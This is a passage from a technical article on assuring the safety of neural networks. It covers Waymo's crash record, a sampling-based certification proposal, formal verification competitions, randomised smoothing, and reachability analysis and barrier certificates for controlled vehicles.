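| Head-on crash that set off an airbag | 13 | 9 | not statistically significant |
| Deaths alone | not reported | not reported | too few miles |

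Chance is unlikely to explain the differences in the first four rows. With three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 0.029 per million miles, less than a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

Driving more miles does not correct an unfair comparison. Waymo adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive within each city, but lacks the data to adjust them for time of day. Its comparison excludes freeways, and its main cities get little snow. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the record can't be used to compare the cars with a sober, attentive driver. But it is hard to believe that bias explains the whole difference in serious injuries, because it would have to inflate the human rate almost twentyfold.

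An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a smaller but still large advantage. It reports that from 2021 to 2024, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The results varied between cities, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The news site Electrek noted that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8 percent of human crashes, which could exaggerate Waymo's advantage. In *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS researchers limit their conclusions to the driverless vehicles they studied. They could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

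Waymo says that it hasn't yet driven enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths with human drivers. Its total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. The threshold is also based on a national average that includes freeways and motorcycles, so it is the wrong benchmark for a robotaxi on city streets.

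The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the miles would leave too few for each version, and studies of other safety features do the same. The pooled figures are good evidence that the service has prevented injuries, but weaker evidence about a version released last week, which might have a new fault. For each new release, Waymo relies on a separate safety case and later uses the crash record to check that process.

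Even if some kind of failure had never occurred in all those miles, its hourly rate could still be as high as about 280 times aviation's limit under the 3/n rule.

### A proposal to certify by sampling

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage scheme for certifying neural networks before release. Levy and Perl, both at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, observe that the main laws and frameworks on AI require acceptable risk without giving a number or a method for checking it.

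In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the set of perturbations it covers. Levy and Perl treat the acceptable probability as a value judgement, like a speed limit, which engineers cannot derive from the system. In the second stage, the developer estimates the actual failure probability by sampling. The system is certified only if the upper bound on the estimate is no higher than the authority's limit.

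Their worked case is an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. The authority divides this limit among several causes of failure:

Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ 10⁻⁹

Here εᵢ is one kind of disturbance, such as glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise, and ωᵢ is how often it occurs. Suppose noise is always present, glare occurs 1 percent of the time and scratches 0.1 percent. The authority could then allow failure probabilities of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ under noise, 4 × 10⁻⁸ under glare and 10⁻⁷ with scratches, which add up to 10⁻⁹ when weighted by frequency. This gives the developer a separate target for each disturbance, but the total depends on how well the frequencies are estimated and whether the list leaves out a disturbance.

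The sampling uses a method called RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, which needs no access to the network's parameters. For a single picture of a pedestrian, it works as follows:

1. Generate many copies of the picture, each with a random change from the perturbation set.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence that it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard statistical test called Anderson-Darling.
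4. If they don't, rescale them with a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ and chooses λ to make the result as close to a bell curve as possible.
5. Count how many standard deviations lie between the average score and the level that would mean a wrong answer, and read the probability of exceeding that level from the bell curve.

In an example from Levy and Katz's *RoMA* (2021), the scores fitted a bell curve only after rescaling with λ = 0.534. The failure level was then 3.71 standard deviations above the average, and the network's robustness score for that input was 99.98 percent.

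A second method, gRoMA, extends RoMA to a whole category, such as pedestrians. It draws random pictures from the category, applies RoMA to each one the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average, then gives the estimate a margin of error.

Levy and Perl cite two checks of RoMA against exact answers. The first used small, 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance, for which a slower method can calculate the exact probability. RoMA was off by less than 1 percent and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. The second measured how well language models tolerate random typing errors. RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44 and 93.94 percent in two cases where the true values were 94.61 and 93.84 percent.

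### Whether the certificate can reach one in a billion

These checks show that RoMA can measure failure probabilities of a few percent, but they don't support a claim about a probability of 10⁻⁹. An error of one percentage point is 10 million times the probability that the braking certificate is supposed to establish. In the second typing test, RoMA also slightly overestimated robustness, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

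The number of samples is a larger obstacle. Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate it in advance, but they don't give the result. For a one-sided margin m and 99 percent confidence, the inequality requires:

n = ln(100) / (2m²)

An estimated failure probability cannot be below zero, so certifying a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires a margin no larger than 10⁻⁹. The formula then gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. In gRoMA, each sample is a separate picture of a pedestrian, with its own set of altered copies. Nobody has that many pictures, and testing them at a million per second would take about 73,000 years.

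Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and could force developers to abandon models that are safe enough. The inequality has to hold for any set of scores between 0 and 1, however widely they vary, so it makes no use of the fact that failures are rare. Counting failures requires far fewer samples at this level. If no failures occur, the calculation at the start of this section gives 4.6 billion samples for the same limit at 99 percent confidence, which is 500 million times fewer. Each sample still has to be a fresh random picture from real use. A billion altered copies of the same thousand pictures would provide very little evidence about how the model handles new scenes.

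A more basic problem is that gRoMA tests only pictures that the network already classifies correctly. If a detector misses 3 percent of pedestrians, the method discards those pictures and tests the rest, so the detector could still receive a certificate for one failure in a billion. The certificate would describe only how stable the correct answers are, so the authority would need a separate limit on accuracy.

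The units also don't match, because the limit is a rate per hour and the method estimates a probability per altered picture. At 30 pictures a second, a probability of 10⁻⁹ per picture means one wrong picture about every 9,300 hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to keep its probability of failure over a ten-hour flight to 10⁻⁹. Their conversion treats every wrong output as a system failure, which is too strict for a brake, but a less strict one would need to account for how errors cluster.

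Finally, the method uses the bell curve to estimate probabilities where there are no data. On a normal distribution, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the average, but a sample of 1,000 altered pictures will rarely contain anything beyond about three and a half. The Anderson-Darling test can therefore show that the middle of the distribution looks normal, but there are no data to test at six standard deviations. Suppose one random change in a million, perhaps a speck in the wrong place, makes the detector fail. A sample of 1,000 would miss it 99.9 percent of the time, and the fitted curve could still give a probability of 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too low. Levy and Perl warn that a narrow but catastrophic weakness could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

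Levy and Perl list other limits. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the perturbation set, and the authority might choose a set that misses the real hazards. Neither method has decades of industrial use behind it, as aviation's software standards do. At 99 percent confidence, up to one in a hundred systems that exceed the limit could still pass. The braking case is a proof of concept, and they say full validation would require a real deployed system.

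They offer two fallbacks for scores that do not fit a bell curve, as often happens with typing errors. One is to count every possible change exactly, which is feasible only for small networks or small sets of changes. The other is to narrow or redefine the perturbation set until the scores fit, for instance by replacing words with similar words instead of introducing typing errors. The calculation then works, but the result does not cover typing errors, which people will still make. An authority that accepts the substitute should state that the certificate excludes them, as Levy and Perl recommend for any part of the input that the test does not cover.

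None of these objections applies to the division into two stages, because it does not depend on RoMA. If an authority publishes the limit and the perturbation set before the test, a developer cannot choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results, and another laboratory can repeat the test and contradict it. Which body has the power to set the limit is a legal matter. The sampling is also practical for limits that are not too strict. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 23,000 pictures for a margin of one percentage point, and a plain count can show a failure rate below one in a thousand if about 4,600 pictures produce no failures.

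An authority could therefore set a modest limit for the learned component and require other parts of the system to supply the remaining safety. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for the British nuclear industry that took this approach in the early 1990s. Safety assessments could never assume that critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 demands without a failure would demonstrate that level. If a plant needed to be safer than that, its designers had to add separate protection.

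## What can be proved about a neural network

Successful tests can limit how often a network might fail, but they don't show what it will do on an untested input. Formal verification can prove what the network will do across a whole set of inputs by calculating from its parameters instead of running it on examples. The set can be infinite because the calculation covers all the inputs together.

### Proved, counterexample or unknown

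A verification problem consists of a network, an input set and an output requirement. For the pedestrian detector, the input set might be one photograph of a pedestrian and every image that differs from it by at most 2 of 256 levels in each pixel value. If the requirement is that "pedestrian" gets the highest score for every image in the set, the problem is one of local robustness.

A program called a verifier then gives one of three answers. "Proved" means every input in the set meets the requirement. A counterexample is an input in the set that breaks the requirement, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on that input. "Unknown" means the verifier ran out of time or its method was too crude to decide.

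A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" when the requirement is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either "proved" or a counterexample. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Unsound verifiers can be useful for finding counterexamples, but their proofs can't be trusted. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an unsound verifier called SobolBox. It runs the network on selected inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and returns "proved" if the range it found meets the requirement. It can miss a narrow dip in the output between the inputs it tried, so its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound.

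### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist mainly of weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. This network has one input, two ReLUs and one output:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and the requirement is that y is at least 0.3. Interval arithmetic, the simplest sound method, carries the range of possible values through the network:

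1. ReLU(x) lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. y therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

Since 0.2 is below 0.3, the answer is "unknown". The lower bound is too low because it combines ReLU(x) at x = 0.4 with ReLU(x − 0.5) at x = 0.6, and x cannot have both values at once.

Splitting the range at x = 0.5 solves the problem. From 0.4 to 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero, so y equals x and is at least 0.4. From 0.5 to 0.6, ReLU(x) is at least 0.5 and 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.2, so y is at least 0.3. Both halves meet the requirement, so the whole range does too. The true minimum is 0.4, but a lower bound of 0.3 is enough for the proof.

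### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Modern verifiers use tighter bounds than intervals. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines, so that the bound on the output still depends on x. When z lies between −0.1 and 0.1, ReLU(z) is never above the line 0.5z + 0.05, which joins its two end points. Substituting this line for ReLU(x − 0.5) gives:

y ≥ x − 2 × (0.5 × (x − 0.5) + 0.05) = 0.4

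To find an upper bound on y, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU, and it can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives an upper bound of 0.6. Setting it to 0.5 makes the x terms cancel and gives the true maximum, which is also 0.5, so the requirement follows without any splitting. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which has won the competition every year since 2021, searches for good values of α automatically.

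In a deep network, the small gaps between the ReLUs and their lines add up, and the final bound may again be too loose. The verifier then picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately, as the split at x = 0.5 did. It discards each case that it can prove and splits the others again. This method, called branch and bound, is complete for ReLU networks, because once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the remaining problem is linear and a standard algorithm can solve it exactly.

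One competition entrant, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then calculates linear bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN, but it never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting may not explain the whole difference.

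### Why the worst case takes exponential time

With n undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Thirty ReLUs give about a billion combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds let the verifier discard most of these in large groups, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but every known algorithm for finding them can take exponential time. Another NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

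A small network can encode any 3-SAT problem. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when the example clause fails and 0 when it holds, so each clause needs one ReLU. The network also has to rule out values between 0 and 1. The function checked by hand above does this with two ReLUs per variable, since between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. The clauses have a solution exactly when some input makes all these terms zero, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

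Ladner and colleagues include 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers answered all 100 correctly, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in many cases.

Katz and colleagues studied 45 neural networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation, and scores five possible turn advisories. Researchers wrote ten requirements for the networks, which make 186 verification problems. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

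### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. This figure makes verification look easier than it is, because nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The results for individual groups of problems are more informative, and the table combines them with those in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

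| Networks | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 62.5 percent | 61.5 percent |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 64.5 percent | 80.0 percent |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 87.5 percent | 88.5 percent |
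| VGGNet16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 100 percent | 100 percent |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 had only 18 problems, some of which allowed a change to just one pixel. The transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models, are almost 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16 but contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines. Their designers had already shrunk them to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly. The models inside office agents are far larger, and nothing in these results overturns the National Academies committee's judgement that verification could not scale far enough.

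Settling a problem can also mean finding a counterexample, which shows that the network fails the requirement. On networks that read German traffic signs, α,β-CROWN settled 36 of 45 problems in 2026, all 36 with counterexamples. On a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, it proved in 66 of 72 cases that at least one box would still mark the same object after a small change to the picture, though the pictures were only 52 pixels wide.

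Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this makes it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen used current methods of this kind to train classifiers for CIFAR-10. One of them classifies 57.2 percent of ordinary images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 35.5 percent that it stays correct under every change of up to 8 of 255 levels per pixel value. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison does far better on both ordinary and attacked images, but its robustness has only been tested against known attacks, not proved. Buyers who insist on proof currently have to accept a much less accurate classifier.

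The sentence classifiers are the competition's closest equivalent to a filter for an office agent. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. Each verification problem covers every list inside a box drawn around several rewordings of a sentence. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. The proofs do not cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a new rewording could produce a list outside the box. A counterexample inside the box also may not correspond to any sentence.

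### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size, but it gives a guarantee about a modified classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the original network f on each, and outputs the most common class:

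g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P[f(x + η) = c], where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise η follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel value. Suppose the most common class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class has at most p_B. Then g outputs the same class for every picture within this distance of x:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

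The formula works because an attacker who moves the picture by a distance r also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. However the classes are arranged, the probability of the most common class remains at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). This bound is above one half as long as r is less than R, so no other class can become more common.

For example, suppose σ is 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the network outputs "pedestrian" on all of 1,000 noisy copies. By the same calculation as for a test without failures, the tester can be 99.9 percent confident that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or 0.9931. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, so R is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. For a CIFAR-10-sized picture, this covers a change of nearly 3 of 256 levels to every pixel value at once. Using 100,000 copies would increase R only to about 0.95.

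The certificate is probabilistic because p_A is an estimate from a random sample. In this example, the estimate has up to a one in 1,000 chance of being too high. The theorem itself is exact, and it doesn't need RoMA's assumption that the network's scores follow a bell curve, because the tester generates the noise and knows its distribution.

The main drawback is the computation g requires in use. The guarantee applies to g, so a car that runs the original detector once per frame does not benefit from it. At 30 frames a second and 1,000 copies per frame, the car would have to run the detector 30,000 times a second. More noise increases the radius for a given p_A but also obscures distant pedestrians, which lowers p_A.

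### Whether the proof describes the program that runs

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the example checked by hand, the lower bound for x between 0.5 and 0.6 is exactly 0.3. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic gives 0.30000000000000004, and a lower bound that is too high can make a proof wrong. The error is harmless here, but a network performs millions of such operations, and their errors can add up.

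Rounding has already affected the competition's results. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke the requirement on one computer but not on another, so they scored the 2025 entries twice, once requiring counterexamples to reproduce exactly and once with a tolerance of one in a million. On the CIFAR-100 problems, the verifier NNV came first under the exact rule, with 190 proofs out of 200. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and it came last. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites a separate benchmark, designed to expose rounding errors, on which 3 percent of verifiers' answers were wrong.

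The verifier can also analyse a different network from the one in the product. Developers usually write a network in one software framework, export it to an exchange format, and verify the exported copy. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists ways the copy can differ from the original, such as how the software pads the edges of an image or whether the network is still in training mode. A padding mismatch may not cause an error message, so the developer could have a valid proof about the wrong network.

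Their remedy is to define the network once in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Developers can then use the same definition to run the network, calculate its bounds and check certificates from outside verifiers. They can interpret it with exact numbers for a proof or with rounded ones to match the computer's arithmetic. This removes the export step and makes the remaining assumptions visible, but the proof still doesn't cover the fast routines that run on graphics processors, which a car maker would most likely use.

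Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 entrants in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN's only such answer was on a set of problems that its own team had designed to catch unsound verifiers. Another entrant, Act, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers of those problems had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably have scored as well as Act. Act's score is therefore weak evidence that its answers are right, though nobody has shown that they are wrong.

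The best protection is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Users then have to trust only the checker. Such proofs can be very long, but *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a method that makes them 37 to 82 percent smaller and cuts checking time by 30 to 88 percent, while adding 7 to 20 percent to verification time. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Checkable proofs would matter even more for verifiers like Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Vibecheck came second and gave no wrong answers, but few people are likely to have read all its code.

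### Whether a proof survives retraining

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting parameters and the random order of its training examples. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* tests how much the seed affects what a verifier can prove. The researchers trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 images for each.

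The networks were almost equally accurate, averaging 99.5 percent with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But at one perturbation size, the share of images with a proof of robustness averaged 54.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On pictures of frost on Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. By comparison, the largest improvement reported in 11 papers on certified robustness was 9.85 points, and none of those papers gave a confidence interval.

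One reply is that a certificate concerns a particular network, so a maker can train ten and sell the one with the most proofs. The researchers object that this amounts to tuning the network on the test images. They split the 100 images in half and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was above 0.96 for digits but as low as 0.31 for Mars frost, so a network chosen for its results on one set of images might be unremarkable on another.

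Both sides are right about different claims. Each proof holds for the network and image it covers, however the maker chose the network. The variation makes predictions about new images and the next version of the network less reliable. A car maker that retrains its detector therefore has to run the verifier again and can't assume similar results.

The study may overstate how much robustness itself varies. It counts proofs completed within five minutes, so a network can score badly because its proofs are slow, even if it is robust. The networks also had ordinary training, whereas the papers used for comparison are about improving certified robustness, often with special training. The seed might matter less for the networks in those papers.

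### From pixel changes to fog

Most of these proofs cover only tiny changes to a picture. Snow changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, so a proof for changes of 2 levels doesn't cover it. Enlarging the set of inputs doesn't help, because a set wide enough to include a snowy version of a street would also include random static and pictures of empty roads, and no useful detector could give the same answer for all of them.

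A better approach is to describe the weather with a few numbers. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did this for small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. At each position on a route, they generated one clear picture and one in fog, at night or in low sun, then blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_condition − x_clear), for s between 0 and 1

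The verifier had only one unknown, s, instead of thousands of separate pixel values, so it could handle networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs. It divided the range of s into 16 parts at each position and calculated linear bounds on the steering for each part.

To decide how much steering error is acceptable, the researchers used a simple model of the car's motion. A constant steering error δ, in radians, held for T seconds moves a car sideways by approximately:

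v² × T² × δ / (2L)

The car's speed v was 8.94 metres per second (20 mph), and its wheelbase L was 3.005 metres. The researchers set T to 1.85 seconds, based on when cars in the simulator began to leave their lane. The car had 0.668 metres of room on each side, so the largest acceptable error was about 0.84 degrees. A network was certified if the average change in its steering over the whole route, compared with its steering in clear weather, could not exceed this limit.

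The researchers trained two networks for each of two roads, one on clear pictures only and one on all four conditions. Excluding clear weather, where the certificate is trivial, this gave 12 combinations of road, network and condition. The certificate agreed with the simulated driving in ten of them. In the other two, the verifier issued no certificate although the car stayed in its lane. The certificate had to cover fog or darkness whose strength changes from one position to the next, and the researchers found patterns of this kind that pushed the average steering error over the limit, so loose bounds were not the cause. None of the simulated drives included such patterns.

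The method's main advantage over test drives is that it can cover such patterns. One route had 133 positions, so testing every combination of just ten strengths would take 10¹³³ drives, while the calculation took a few minutes. The method can also find problems in conditions that fall between those testers would normally try. For one network trained only on clear pictures, the average error was 37 percent of the limit in full low sun but 187 percent at a strength of 0.6.

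This is the best available reply to the objection about tiny pixel changes, but it has limits. A blend of a clear picture and a foggy one may not look like light fog. The researchers tried a standard fog formula that reproduced the simulator's pictures fairly well, but abandoned it because the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the simulated fog. They left out rain because the simulator draws it with random variation, and they have not yet modelled snow. All the driving took place in a simulator.

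The link between the certified error and staying in the lane is also weaker than the proof itself. The network whose error in full low sun was 37 percent of the permitted limit left its lane on every drive in that condition. The researchers attribute this to the worse result at a strength of 0.6, but the drives used full strength throughout. A better explanation may be that the error was averaged over the route. An error ten times the limit at two of 133 positions would carry the car far out of its lane but raise the average by only 15 percent of the limit. Errors to the left can also cancel errors to the right in the average. Even a correct bound on every steering command would not account for how each mistake moves the car and so changes the next picture the network receives.

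## Guarantees for a whole system in operation

A proof about a steering network covers a single pass from input to output. It leaves out how each command affects the next camera image, and this feedback can make errors shrink or grow.

Suppose a verifier has proved that a network's mistakes never push a car more than 1 centimetre sideways in a tenth of a second. If the steering also removes a tenth of any existing offset in that time, the car stays within 10 centimetres of the middle of its lane. But if the steering responds late and overshoots, so that the offset grows by a tenth instead, the car could be 11.6 metres away after five seconds, even though the proof about the network still holds.

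To cover the whole loop, engineers need a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For a braking car, this can be a pair of equations for speed and distance. The car's state is its speed and distance at one moment. A proof about the loop must show that the state never enters an unsafe set, such as the states in which the car has hit something.

### Reachability analysis

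Reachability analysis calculates every state that a system could get into from a given set of starting states. A simple version has four steps:

1. Describe the possible starting states as a box, with a range for each variable.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that box, for instance by bound propagation.
3. Use the world model to calculate a new box that contains every state possible one time step later.
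4. Repeat from the new box until the end of the chosen period, and check whether any box overlaps the unsafe set.

Suppose a car is about 60 metres from a stationary obstacle and travelling at about 20 metres per second (72 km/h). A verifier has shown that in all the states concerned, the network brakes at between 5 and 7 m/s² until the car stops. The boxes are then:

| Time | Distance left | Speed |
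|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 58 to 62 m | 19 to 21 m/s |
| 1 s | 39.5 to 46.5 m | 12 to 16 m/s |
| 2 s | 26 to 38 m | 5 to 11 m/s |
| 3 s | 17.5 to 36.2 m | 0 to 6 m/s |
| 4 s | 14 to 36.2 m | 0 to 1 m/s |
| 5 s | 13.9 to 36.2 m | 0 m/s |

The distance never reaches zero, so no car that starts in the first box hits the obstacle. The boxes contain some combinations of distance and speed that cannot occur. After two seconds, for example, a car only 26 metres away must be doing 11 m/s, but the box also includes a car at that distance doing 5 m/s. In a more complicated system, these impossible states can accumulate until a box overlaps the unsafe set, and the analysis then fails even though the system is safe.

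An engineer can also work backwards from the unsafe set to find every state that might lead into it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines the two directions, running most of the period forwards and the last few steps backwards. If the forward boxes avoid the unsafe set and the last box also avoids the backward sets, the system is safe for the whole period.

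They tested this on three simulated systems with four to six state variables. One was a simple car controlled by a network with up to 1,000 neurons, over ten seconds of driving. With the largest network, forward analysis alone took 49 minutes, and the combination took 7 minutes to check that the car avoided the unsafe region. For a simplified aircraft with six state variables, checking one second of flight with the largest network still took 70 minutes. On the easiest system, the combination was slower than forward analysis alone. The starting sets were also small. The car's possible starting positions covered a square only 0.05 units wide on a map 24 units across, so covering the whole map would take about 230,000 such squares.

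Faster methods use looser descriptions of the reachable states. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, restrict each description to a nearly linear formula plus an error range, so that a graphics processor can handle many at once. A robot can then calculate reachable sets while it plans its next movements. Their experiments included real hardware and problems with up to 72 dimensions. In some experiments, such as pushing a T-shaped object across a surface, the world model can be a neural network trained on recorded movements. The calculated sets contain every state this learned model allows, but the real object can end up outside them if the model is wrong about how the object slides.

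### Barrier certificates

Reachability analysis covers a fixed period. A barrier certificate can cover unlimited time, using a function B that gives a number for each state x. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use three conditions:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

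B(next state) ≤ λ × B(x) for every state that is not unsafe

λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The system starts with B at or below zero. Multiplying such a number by λ cannot make it positive, so B is still at or below zero after one step, and by the same reasoning after every later step. Since B is positive in every unsafe state, the system never reaches one.

For the braking car, let d be the distance to the obstacle and v the speed, and suppose the brakes can always slow the car by 6 m/s². The car then needs v²/12 metres to stop. An engineer can treat every state in which the car is too close to stop as unsafe, and choose:

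B = v²/12 − d

When B is negative, its size is the car's spare distance. With λ at 0.9 and steps of a tenth of a second, the third condition lets the car use up at most a tenth of its spare distance in each step. At 20 m/s, the car needs 33.3 metres to stop and covers 2 metres per step. If it is 60 metres away, it has 26.7 metres to spare and may keep its speed. At 50 metres it has only 16.7 to spare, so it has to brake. Full braking always satisfies the condition, because the stopping distance then shrinks as fast as the gap does. A learned controller satisfies the condition if it brakes hard enough in every state that isn't unsafe, which a verifier can check.

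For this car, an engineer can write B by hand. For more complicated systems, researchers often train a second neural network as B and then verify that it meets the three conditions. Either way, the proof depends on the world model. If ice limits braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and the certificate no longer applies.

Engineers can allow for some error in the model. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train a controller together with a related kind of certificate, so that the proof holds for every disturbance and model error within stated bounds. In two simulated examples, they certified regions of states up to 78 times larger than an older technique could. Someone still has to establish that the real errors stay within the bounds.

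### Repairing a certificate when a new obstacle appears

A certificate covers only the unsafe set that engineers specified in advance. If a rock falls onto a road in a mine, a truck's old certificate doesn't rule out driving into it. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the new obstacle, repair the certificate inside it, and keep the old controller and certificate everywhere else. They first try changing only the last layer of the network that acts as B, which is a fast calculation. If that fails, they adjust the controller as well, and as a last resort they retrain both. Finally, they check that B cannot rise above zero as the system crosses the edge of the box in either direction.

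They added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four small simulated problems, including a pendulum and a car on a hill. The repair succeeded in all 20 cases. The median time was 29 seconds, but the repair for the first obstacle in the pendulum problem took more than 15 minutes. Retraining everything from scratch succeeded in only three cases within two hours, and in those the repair was 17.3 times faster on average. After five obstacles, the repaired systems scored 16.2 percent lower on their tasks than the original controllers.

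The method checks the conditions at points on a grid, with a safety margin to cover the states between them. The grid limits how many variables the system can have. With 100 points per variable, two variables require 10,000 points and six require a trillion.

A repair that takes 29 seconds is also too slow to help a car avoid a child who runs into the road. Lv and colleagues intend it for lasting changes in places such as mines, and recommend monitoring and intervention for temporary obstacles. They compared the two approaches over 200 runs for each problem and number of obstacles. On one problem with three obstacles, the repaired controller succeeded in every run and used 96 seconds of computing time in total. The monitor intervened 1,354 times, used 573 seconds and succeeded in 97 percent of runs.

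### Runtime guards and the safe following distance

A runtime guard is a simpler, separately checked component that overrides the learned controller when the system is about to cross a limit. The controller proposes an action, and a monitor calculates whether the system would still be within the limit afterwards. If so, the action goes ahead; otherwise a simple fallback, such as full braking, takes over.

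For a car following another at the same speed, the limit can be the gap it needs in case the car in front brakes as hard as it can:

safe gap = v × t + v²/(2b₁) − v²/(2b₂)

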